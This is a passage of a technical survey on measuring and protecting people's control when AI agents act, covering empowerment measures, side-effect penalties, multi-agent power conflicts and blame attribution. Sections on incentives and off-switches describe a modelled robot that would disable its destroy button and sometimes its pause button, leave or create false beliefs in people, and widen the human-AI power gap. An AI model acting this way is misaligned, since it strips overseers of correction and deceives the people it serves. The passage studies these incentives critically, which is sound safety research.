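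The agent with two buttons, where one press in ten goes wrong, illustrates both bounds. Its capability is 0.9 for each direction, so its individual power with ζ = 1 is 0.85 bits. By the observer's argument, its empowerment must be at least 0.53 bits, and its actual empowerment equals this bound.

High empowerment guarantees nothing about goals, as the lamp showed. Even information about the goal itself isn't enough. Suppose someone swaps the wires behind two buttons that each worked 90% of the time. An observer can still tell which button the person wanted, so the information stays at 0.9 bits, but the person now never gets what they want. (The example assumes that they keep pressing the labelled button, when most people would soon learn to press the other one.)

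Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. The rankings by empowerment and by the guaranteed minimum, which rises with individual power, had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order. Every outcome was a goal and no wires were swapped, which made the two measures more likely to agree.

### Estimating it from records

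An investigator usually can't observe what a person would have done with a different goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second guaranteed minimum from records of real use, using only how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how often they would satisfy a goal on the list by chance.

Suppose the list has four goals and each episode satisfies exactly one, so the chance rate is 25%. If people succeed 90% of the time, the records contain at least 1.37 bits of information about their goals. If another agent enters the environment and success falls to 50%, this minimum drops to 0.21 bits. But if that agent makes people fail every time, the minimum rises to 0.42 bits, because consistent failure also reveals information about what they were trying to do. An investigator therefore has to check the success rate as well.

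They intend this figure for monitoring and advise against training on it, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly suggests trying formal measures of control but warns that they may not be suitable objectives for an AI agent. It adds that heavy use of AI doesn't reliably show that people have lost control, since those who let AI write all their code may be getting exactly what they want.

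### People who choose badly

The first inequality fails when people make mistakes, because empowerment assumes that they can use every option. In Heitzig and Potham's example, each item on a menu satisfies a different goal. The person is more likely to pick the item they want than any other item, but the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the menu. The table sets ζ to 2 and uses a person who is 7.4 times as likely to pick the right item as any particular wrong one.

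| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 bits | −1.05 bits |

A robot that maximised empowerment would make the menu as long as possible, while one that maximised individual power would stop at six items. Stopping at six is more sensible but still not very considerate. With ζ at 2, the menu length that maximises individual power leaves the person with only a little more than an even chance of getting what they want, however careful they are, because the robot gives a more careful person a longer menu. Raising ζ to 4 would lift that chance to about 75%.

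### Adding people up

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those with less:

Aggregate power = −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. With ξ at 1, two people who share four bits score as follows:

| Individual power | Plain sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
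| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 bits |

A plain sum, such as the one Yang and colleagues tried in their grids, gives all three divisions the same score, while the aggregate scores the equal one highest. Heitzig and Potham also express the weighting in numbers of options. If a robot takes away one of a person's 100 options, it can make up for that by giving two more to another person who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

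The choice of ξ = 1 was partly meant to protect a person's last binary choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each. If the robot takes one person's bit, no gain for the other can raise the aggregate above where it started. But this protection holds only against gains to one other person. With three people at 1 bit each, taking one person's bit raises the aggregate if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. The 2026 paper shows that, in general, gains to k other people can never justify the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to 1,000 others would therefore require ξ to be about 10.

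The aggregate also doesn't depend on who had what before. In the corridor, the helper's box swapped the user's and the bystander's numbers of outcomes. If each outcome is a goal, the swap leaves both the aggregate and the plain sum unchanged. An aversion to inequality discourages a robot from taking from the weaker party, but not from swapping two people's positions.

Two further steps turn aggregate power into an objective for a robot. One combines it over time, favouring a steady level over one that rises and falls. The other combines it over uncertain futures, favouring predictable ones. The robot then picks an action more often the more long-term aggregate power it offers, but doesn't always pick the best one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might sacrifice those.

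### What a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in several simplified situations. In one, a person orders a robot to do A or B and makes a mistake one time in ten. The robot can obey at once or first ask for confirmation, starting again if an answer doesn't match. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the person, the person's capability for each order is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot would ask once. More questions would prevent more mistakes but take more time.

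The robot would also commit in advance to how it will react, for example by labelling its buttons. People can plan better when they know what a button does, which raises their capability for many goals without the robot having to guess which goal they have. The proof covers one perfectly rational person. With less formal arguments, Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms that help people coordinate, and usually to divide resources equally. It might still give everything to one person if power rose steeply enough with resources.

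The result on off-switches needs more caution. In the model, the robot's help raises a person's power from x bits to y bits, and a working pause or destroy button adds another bit. The robot decides whether to leave each button working. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. With x at 90, y at 100 and a discount factor of 0.99 for the robot, they find that it leaves the pause button working if it expects to be paused in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps.

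That figure appears to come from a mistake. The proof scores a state with y bits of power as −1/y, but the paper's objective gives −2^(−y) when the relevant parameters are 1. With the second formula, the robot would disable the pause button if it expected to be paused for more than about one step in 1,000. This limit, as a fraction of steps, is roughly 1 / (2^d − 1), where d is the number of bits the robot's help is worth. A robot worth one bit would always accept the button, and one worth two bits would accept being paused for about a third of the time. Each extra bit after that roughly halves the limit, so more helpful robots would accept less pausing.

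### Incentives nobody wants

Heitzig and Potham list several possibly unwelcome effects, including the robot's resistance to being paused or destroyed. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose everyone in a group would cooperate only if they expected the others to, and those expectations were wrong. Correcting them could lower everyone's capability, so the robot would have a reason to leave the error in place or to create it.

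The objective might also widen the power gap between people and AI as a side effect. If a robot does research and shares all its findings, people gain some power, but the robot gains more if it alone can understand some of the findings. The objective measures only human power, so it doesn't account for this gap.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they raise aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. That defence depends on the measure being right, and they doubt this enough to avoid maximising the measure fully. They also suggest penalising the difference between people's beliefs and the robot's own model to discourage deception, and making the robot assume it might break down or become malicious so that it has less reason to make people depend on it.

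The only experiment is a small one in the 2025 paper. A simulated person stands behind a locked door that only the robot can open, and every open cell in the grid counts as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment didn't compare this robot with one that maximised the person's empowerment, which might well have done the same, since opening the door also adds distinguishable outcomes. It also included only one person, so it couldn't test the rule for combining measurements across people. The 2026 paper mentions a planned companion with empirical tests and methods for larger environments, but the companion doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026.

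### When one agent's mistakes are another's power

Other researchers measure an agent's power by how much reward it could collect, averaged over many possible goals. Alex Turner and colleagues first defined this quantity, which they call POWER, for a single agent.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) extends POWER to several players by fixing everyone's strategy and measuring how well each player could do by changing only their own. The main result concerns games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. In these games, the players' combined POWER is at least that total, and equals it only if everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others.

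In one game, two people each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't, so their scores always sum to zero. If both always show heads, each could win every round by choosing the best response to the other's habit, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, the sum falls to 0, because neither can predict the other well enough to do better than break even on average. Stavrianos uses "power-scarcity" for the general tendency that, as players improve, one can gain POWER only at another's expense.

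The theorem applies to strict rivals, but most agents that share a building aren't rivals. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) examines what happens when two agents' goals are unrelated.

### Two agents in a maze

Researchers at Gladstone AI simulated an agent H, standing for a human, and an agent A, standing for a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells. Each goal assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions, and they drew H's and A's rewards independently. For each of many goals, H first learned the best policy while A moved at random. The researchers then froze H's policy and let A learn the best response to it, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person.

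The maze experiment measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across every pair of positions. A negative correlation means that situations good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. The correlation was about −0.5 in an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid. In the maze, it depended on how far ahead the agents planned and on whether they could occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
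|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share a cell, neither could block the other, yet their interests still conflicted. In one position, H had a POWER of 0.680 when A was in a corridor, but 0.653 when A was at a junction and had more places to go. This is probably because H's reward depends on where both agents end up, and H can't predict A's next move. Suppose H has two moves. If A has only one, H can pick the better of two known rewards and expect 0.67, but if A has two, H has to choose between two averages and can expect only 0.62. A had learned H's policy and could predict its moves, which would explain why A's POWER hardly depended on where H was.

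Stopping the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects at the two planning ranges. Short-sighted agents each lost POWER when they were adjacent, because they blocked each other's moves. H's POWER in the first position, where A was beside it, fell from 0.680 to 0.640. Both agents did better apart, so their interests conflicted slightly less.

Far-sighted agents conflicted more because A could trap H. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and A's POWER was highest, and H's especially low, when H was inside and A was close enough to block the exit. Although nobody had given A a hostile goal, its rewards depended on both agents' positions, so being able to hold H in place was useful for many of them. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, so a check with short-sighted agents would have missed it.

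Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as anecdotal rather than systematic. The correlations come from one maze with one kind of random reward, and they note that real rewards are sparser. The reward scheme also creates some of the conflict, because it makes H's reward depend as much on A's position as on H's own. On the small grid, the conflict disappeared once the correlation between the two agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

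The correlation compares different positions in the maze, not different behaviour by A, so a negative value also isn't evidence that A reduced H's POWER. The natural reference policy is the random A that H first learned alongside. For short-sighted agents that can share a cell, H's POWER should be about the same with the trained A as with the random one. The trained A chooses its next cell by its own rewards, which are unrelated to H's, so its next move is effectively random to H. The strongest conflict in the table, −0.54, is therefore compatible with almost no disempowerment. In the dead-end corridor, the same comparison would probably show a real loss, since a trained A could stay at the exit and a random one would soon wander away.

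## Training agents not to reduce others' control

Once designers can measure what a bystander loses, they can include the measurement in an agent's training. They can add the bystander's control to the objective, subtract a penalty for losses, or set a limit on losses. Let U be the user's control after an action, B the bystander's control after it, and B₀ the control the bystander would have had under the reference policy. The agent then chooses the action with:

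- Sum: the highest U + w × B
- Penalty: the highest U − β × max(0, B₀ − B)
- Limit: the highest U, among actions for which B₀ − B is at most L

The weights w and β set how much the bystander counts, and L is the largest loss the designer will accept.

Suppose a helper has time for one action. It can push a box away from the user and into the bystander's corridor, step aside to let the user past, or clear some clutter from around the bystander. If it did nothing, the bystander would have 2 bits of control. In the table, w and β are both 1, and L is 0.5 bits.

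| Action | User | Bystander | Sum | With penalty | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 2 | No |
| Step aside | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 3.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Clear the clutter | 1 bit | 4 bits | 5 | 1 | Yes |

The helper clears the clutter under the sum, pushes the box under the penalty and steps aside under the limit. The penalty would also make it step aside if β were above 1.5, but no value of w would make it step aside under the sum. It pushes the box when w is below two thirds and clears the clutter when w is above that. The sum rewards improving the bystander's situation as well as avoiding damage, so a harmless action that mainly helps the user can score lower than some other action at every weight.

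The limit is less flexible. It doesn't penalize the helper for a loss of 0.49 bits, but it forbids a loss of 0.51 no matter how much the user would gain. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object to hard limits for this reason in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward. With a suitable weight, a penalty would stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still let it make the omelette.

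### Adding the bystander's control to the objective

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on joint empowerment, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this approach in the 110 variations of their hallway grid, where each person had to pick up a key before reaching a goal. They had expected that simply adding the bystander's empowerment would not fully solve the problem.

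They analysed the 106 layouts in which an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. They report that joint empowerment raised the bystander's control in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. (The appendix to the November version reverses these shares, counting 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without.) Where the bystander's control rose, it averaged 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. This gain was highly significant but small, so joint empowerment mostly returned the bystander to about the level of control they would have had with a random assistant.

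Across the 106 layouts, the user received significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more than when the assistant served only the user. In the original hallway grid, the user also had less control, though both people still did better than with a random assistant.

The user may not have had to lose anything, since the assistant could have freed the bystander by stepping aside. But the sum also rewards an assistant for spending time on the bystander. A penalty would not, so comparing the two would help to show how much of the user's loss comes from protecting the bystander and how much from helping them. Yang and colleagues tested only the sum. They suggest that an assistant that accepts a worse result for its user to preserve someone else's agency may be better aligned with society's values, but they leave the question open.

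They also say there is no correct answer to how much each person should count. Even in the simple case of the two corridors, equal weights give the assistant no reason to prefer either choice, because pushing the box leaves the sum unchanged.

With more bystanders, the weights become harder to choose. If 20 bystanders each count as much as the user, an action that gives each of them 0.1 bits outscores one that gives the user 1.9. If the designer divides each bystander's weight by 20, trapping one who had 1.58 bits lowers the assistant's score by only 0.08, so almost any gain for the user would outweigh it. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate partly avoids this problem by giving more weight to people with less power. A separate limit for each bystander would protect the trapped person, but with many bystanders, every useful action might break somebody's limit. Yang and colleagues add that the assistant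 would have to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic.

### Penalties that protect the agent's own options

Researchers have studied penalties mainly as a way to prevent side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its task. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, give the agent this reward at each step:

Reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

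The baseline is usually the state that a reference policy would have produced. Their measure of deviation is relative reachability:

Deviation = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

Reachability is narrower here than in the rest of the subject because it covers only what the acting agent could bring about. It is 1 for the state the agent is in and 0 for a state it can never reach. With a discount factor of 0.99, it falls by 1% for each step the agent needs. If a moved box lengthens the route to a state from three steps to eight, that state adds about 0.05 to the total before averaging. If the box makes the state unreachable, the state adds 0.97. States that become easier to reach don't cancel these losses.

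In one test, the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. Krakovna and colleagues first tried a cruder penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Neither route lets the agent return to exactly that state, so both incurred the full penalty and the agent took the shorter one. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable.

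Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals rather than states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each one, the agent learns how much reward it could still collect after a given action, and the penalty compares this with what it could collect after doing nothing:

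Reward = task reward − λ × (sum of absolute changes) / (sum of amounts after doing nothing)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could collect 10 of one and 5 of the other after doing nothing. If an action changes these amounts to 8 and 6, the changes add up to 3, which is 0.2 of the original total of 15. Multiplying this ratio by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, gives a penalty of 0.13. The penalty includes gains because otherwise an agent that avoided shutdown would increase the rewards available to it without being penalized.

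Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. The value of λ mattered more. At low values, the agent caused side effects again. Above 1, it never reached its goal, because doing so would have ended the episode and eliminated all the auxiliary rewards.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting λ while the agent operates. It can use other scores in place of attainable rewards, and it gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so its penalty acts something like a limit. Someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable, and a bystander's loss of an exit would count only if the definition included it.

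Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both protect what the acting agent can do. Suppose a helper that can push and pull boxes leaves one beside a bystander, who can't move it and so loses an exit. The helper could retrieve the box in a few steps, so its own options have barely changed and the penalty is small. If the helper could only push, the same box might incur a larger penalty, even if nobody else were in the building.

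These methods can still protect people indirectly. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent taking the direct route would run into a person pacing back and forth and remove them from the grid. The penalised agent avoided the collision, probably because its random rewards depended on the state of the whole grid, including the person.

A designer could instead penalize reductions in the bystander's empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty would miss cases where an agent swaps one option for another, such as replacing a dish of sushi with a vase. Similarly, if a helper closed off the kitchen and opened a broom cupboard, the bystander could reach as many rooms as before and the penalty would be zero. Relative reachability, calculated for the bystander, would penalize the loss of the kitchen.

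### Agents that consider who comes next

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, base the extra reward on other agents' prospects. In their main set-up, the acting agent finishes its task before others use the same environment, each following a fixed policy. Leaving out discounting, its reward on reaching the final state is:

Reward = α1 × own reward + α2 × value of the final state to others

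The value is the reward the others can expect to collect from that state onwards. The acting agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so it averages the value over a list of possibilities, weighted by probability. One variant uses the worst possibility instead. Another caps each value at its level in the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by raising it above that level.

In a 2021 version of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues compare these rules in a game where several agents want to play with the same doll. With the average, the acting agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it left the doll where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. With the capped version, it did not move the doll, because doing so would have made one agent worse off.

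In their 2022 experiments, Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it matters whose abilities go into the calculation. One agent prepared a meal in a kitchen, and another cooked there afterwards. The researchers compared the considerate agent with one that ignored the next cook and one that valued the final state by what it could itself do there.

When the two cooks had the same abilities, the first cook only had to consider its own future tasks to avoid leaving the fridge open and spoiling the remaining food. In two scenarios where their abilities differed, the considerate agent was sometimes better at avoiding harm. This supports the objection that penalties based on the agent's own options reliably protect other people only if those people can do the same things as the agent.

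In the 2021 version, Alamdari and colleagues also let two agents work at the same time in a workshop with one key. Each agent needed the key to make a box, and each step carried a one-point penalty. The second agent followed a fixed routine and waited if the key was missing. The table shows the results of increasing the weight on the second agent's reward, with α1 fixed at 1.

| Weight on the second agent | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
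|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the acting agent gave the lowest weights to the second agent's score, it left with the key, and the second agent could never finish. Returning the key lowered the acting agent's score by one point and saved the second agent 90, so even a small weight, anything above 1/90, was enough to make it return the key. The acting agent let the second agent go first only when the weight was above 1. Going second moved eight points from the acting agent to the second agent without changing the total.

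Placing a high weight on one person can also lead the acting agent to restrict someone else. In another example, the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points when someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the acting agent walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

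These rewards depend on what other people want, which the agent's designers would have to find out. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version closer to a measure of control, in which the extra reward depends on whether others can still start the tasks they might attempt. If ten tasks are equally likely and others can still start eight of them, the extra reward is 0.8 × α2. This version would miss an obstacle that makes a task fail halfway through.

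They acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent might avoid finishing to postpone a bad final score. They prove that the agent will finish if every step is penalized and there is no discounting, provided finishing is always possible. A designer could also make the weight on others negative and train an agent to harm them, much as changing a sign turned the game companion into an opponent.

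*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing side-effect method to cover some effects on what other agents know. Such effects matter for control. If a helper moves a key without telling anyone, its owner can't use it until they find it, even though it may still be within reach. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving larger weights to people or groups who expect lower returns, but adds no new experiments.

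### When a penalty rewards interference

A penalty that compares the present with the wrong baseline can encourage an agent to stop people from acting. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person who will eat it. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

Agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away when the baseline was the starting state, because the person eating it would have counted as a loss of possibilities. They left it alone when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because the person would have eaten it in that case too.

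Comparing with inaction over the whole episode causes a different problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase kept counting as a deviation. The agent therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

To prevent this, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, a baseline they call stepwise inaction. They also simulate several more steps of inaction to catch delayed effects. The table shows how versions of the penalty performed in their five tests.

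| Penalty | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids a pacing person | Leaves the off-switch working | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
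| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Much of the difference comes from the baseline and whether gains are penalized, rather than from the choice between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains.

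However, stepwise inaction has the drawback for bystanders that it penalizes a helper only once for pushing a box into their corridor, because doing nothing afterwards would also leave the box there. A single penalty of 0.58 bits may be worth accepting for an advantage the user keeps for the next 50 steps. If the reference were instead a helper that stayed idle for the whole episode, the penalty would recur at every step, giving the actual helper a reason to clear the corridor later.

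Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee.

The same problem arises when the penalty measures a person's control. In the earlier tunnel example, the person's empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.58 and then 1 as they walk in, but stays at 2 bits for all three steps if an assistant blocks the entrance. The table shows the total penalty in bits, counting only losses.

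| Comparison | Assistant stays out of the way | Assistant blocks the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, at each step | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Idle assistant, at each step | 0 | 0.32 |
| Idle assistant, total over three steps | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty compares the person's control with its level in the starting state, the assistant does better by keeping the person out. Comparing it at each step with what it would be if the assistant were idle removes that incentive. But if the penalty uses the total over the three steps, blocking the tunnel counts as a gain of about 1.1 bits, which cancels the loss at the first step.

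The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. It leaves out tasks that would have been impossible if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. For example, if the person eats the sushi by default, a task that requires uneaten sushi doesn't count. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

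### Limiting what others can do to the agent

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to limit their partners' power over them. They define a partner's power as the most reward the learning agent could lose if the partner changed a single action. The agent's objective is its task reward minus λ times this power, summed over the episode.

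In a simple game, one action earns 3 points but lets the other player take them all away, while a safe action always earns 2. The risky action scores 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe one when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained pairs of agents to cook soup. The agents could make nine soups if one used a shared pot and the other its own, but then the second agent could ruin the first one's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. They could make only eight if each used its own pot. One training method, SBPR, occasionally replaced the partner's action with a harmful one. The other, PRIM, subtracted the power penalty at every step. The table shows results with λ at 0.25.

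| Training | Task reward | Partner's power over agent 0 | Partner's power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

Both methods reduced the reward by about a tenth and greatly reduced each agent's power over the other. In a second version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points, and Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001. PRIM reduced the average power over one agent from about 140,000 to 138, and over the other from about 242,000 to 132. SBPR did not reliably reduce it, because harmful actions were too rare during training for the agents to learn much from them.

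The agents became safer for each other because both had the same objective and could work separately. The objective gives an agent no reason to protect a bystander's options and may even encourage the agent to reduce them, since locking a partner out of the kitchen prevents that partner from ruining soup.

A designer could reverse the measure and penalise an agent for its own power over a bystander. But the definition covers only harm the agent could still do with its next action. Li and Dennis note that an agent has no power over another if all its actions are equally bad for that other agent. An agent that had permanently sealed a bystander's door might therefore receive no further penalty, while one standing beside an open door it could shut would be penalised at every step.

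## Who caused a loss of control, and whether it was a harm

Measuring a fall in someone's control doesn't establish who caused it or whether it harmed them. The usual test compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. This test can give the result that no agent caused the loss, even when the agents plainly caused it together.

### Two boxes in one exit

Suppose two robots each put a box in the same exit of the bystander's corridor, and either box alone would block it. The bystander had three distinguishable outcomes and now has two, a loss of 0.58 bits. If an investigator reruns the episode without robot A's box, robot B's box still blocks the exit, so the bystander still has two outcomes. Removing only robot B's box gives the same result. Comparing each rerun with the original episode therefore attributes no loss to either robot, although together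 they caused a loss of 0.58 bits.

One-at-a-time comparisons can also overstate the total loss. When three pedestrians and a robot block someone on all four sides, removing any one of them restores 1 bit of control. The four comparisons add up to 4 bits, but the person could lose at most 2.32.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, avoids both errors. The investigator introduces the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one adds to the loss. An agent's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders.

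| Order | Robot A adds | Robot B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |
| B, then A | 0 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Average | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |

The robot and the three pedestrians get 0.58 bits each. The calculation requires computing the bystander's control with every possible subset of the agents. For 20 robots, there are over a million subsets, so large problems require sampling.

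### What a division of blame can and can't satisfy

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams of agents that share a reward. It divides among the agents the gap between the reward the team could have earned and the reward it did earn. In one experiment, four agents all made the wrong choice at every step, and at least two had to switch for the team to do better. As with the stacked boxes, comparisons that switched one agent at a time assigned no blame, while the Shapley value distributed the whole loss. When one agent's switch was enough, the one-at-a-time comparisons assigned blame that added up to more than the loss.

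They also prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- the shares add up to the whole loss;
- agents that contribute equally get equal shares;
- an agent that makes no difference gets no blame;
- an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do.

The Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for a more helpful action. Suppose two helpers could lift a beam together and give a trapped person 2 bits of control. Helper A has time either to help with the beam or to clear a crate alone, which would give the person 0.2 bits. Helper B does nothing, and has nothing useful to do alone. If A waits at the beam, it gets 0.1 bits of the blame and B gets 1.9. If A clears the crate, the person is better off, but A's blame rises to 0.9 bits because B could no longer have lifted the beam by joining in. Training on these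 shares could therefore teach A to wait at the beam. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another rule that weakens this incentive but leaves some of the loss unassigned, and they conclude that no single method is best.

How much blame an agent gets also depends on what the investigator compares it with. The method compares each agent with the best it could have done. Suppose a third robot stood near the stacked boxes and could have cleared both. It gets no blame if the investigator compares each robot with an idle one. If the comparison is with the best each robot could have done, the third robot gets 0.39 bits of blame and the two that placed the boxes get 0.10 bits each.

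Agents' shares of responsibility can also differ because their abilities differed. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed 20% of the time for one car and 60% for the other. If both had braked, they would still have crashed 12% of the time, so the responsibility to be divided is 0.88. The car with the better chance of stopping gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24.

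### Causes of a single event

Dividing an average loss doesn't identify what caused a particular person to be trapped on a particular day. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) starts from the but-for test used in law, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. A set of actions can pass this test together, as the two boxes do. A well-known definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl relaxes the test by letting the investigator hold other actions fixed as they actually happened.

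Holding an event fixed when testing for causes can lead an investigator to blame someone who had no influence on the outcome. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. If the investigator holds the poisoned wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had done that, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

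In their own definition, an action in a but-for set counts as a cause only if changing the actions in the set would not have changed what the agent knew when it acted, so the order of the boxes matters. If neither robot could see the other's box, both actions are causes. If B saw A's box before adding its own, but would have put its box in an empty exit too, only A's action is a cause. The Shapley value gives each robot 0.29 bits in both cases.

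The researchers tested the definitions on a card game played by two teams of two. Correcting the older definitions changed the teammates' responsibility scores by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. The researchers assumed they knew every player's policy and all the random events, which an investigator in a real building would not know.

Developers face a similar problem when a team of AI agents fails at a task. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. There is no such step in the case of the two stacked boxes, and even when there is one, it can be hard to find. In an experiment in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), direct screening by a language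 model found the right agent in 53% of a hand-made set of failures but the right step in only 19%.

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested the two-box structure using lost and delayed messages in a simulated payment system. In 70 episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time never identified the cause in these episodes. The Shapley value and a search for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss both identified it in all 70. A method that examined only the agent's decisions attributed the loss to the agent every time the messages were at fault. The agents were simple programs, so their runs could be repeated exactly.

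In some cases no single agent stands out as the cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and attributes it only to the agents as a group. The flock that loses control by aligning follows the same pattern. A Shapley division would still give every member a share, but that wouldn't be evidence that any of them did something wrong.

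### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action:

Harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the rest.

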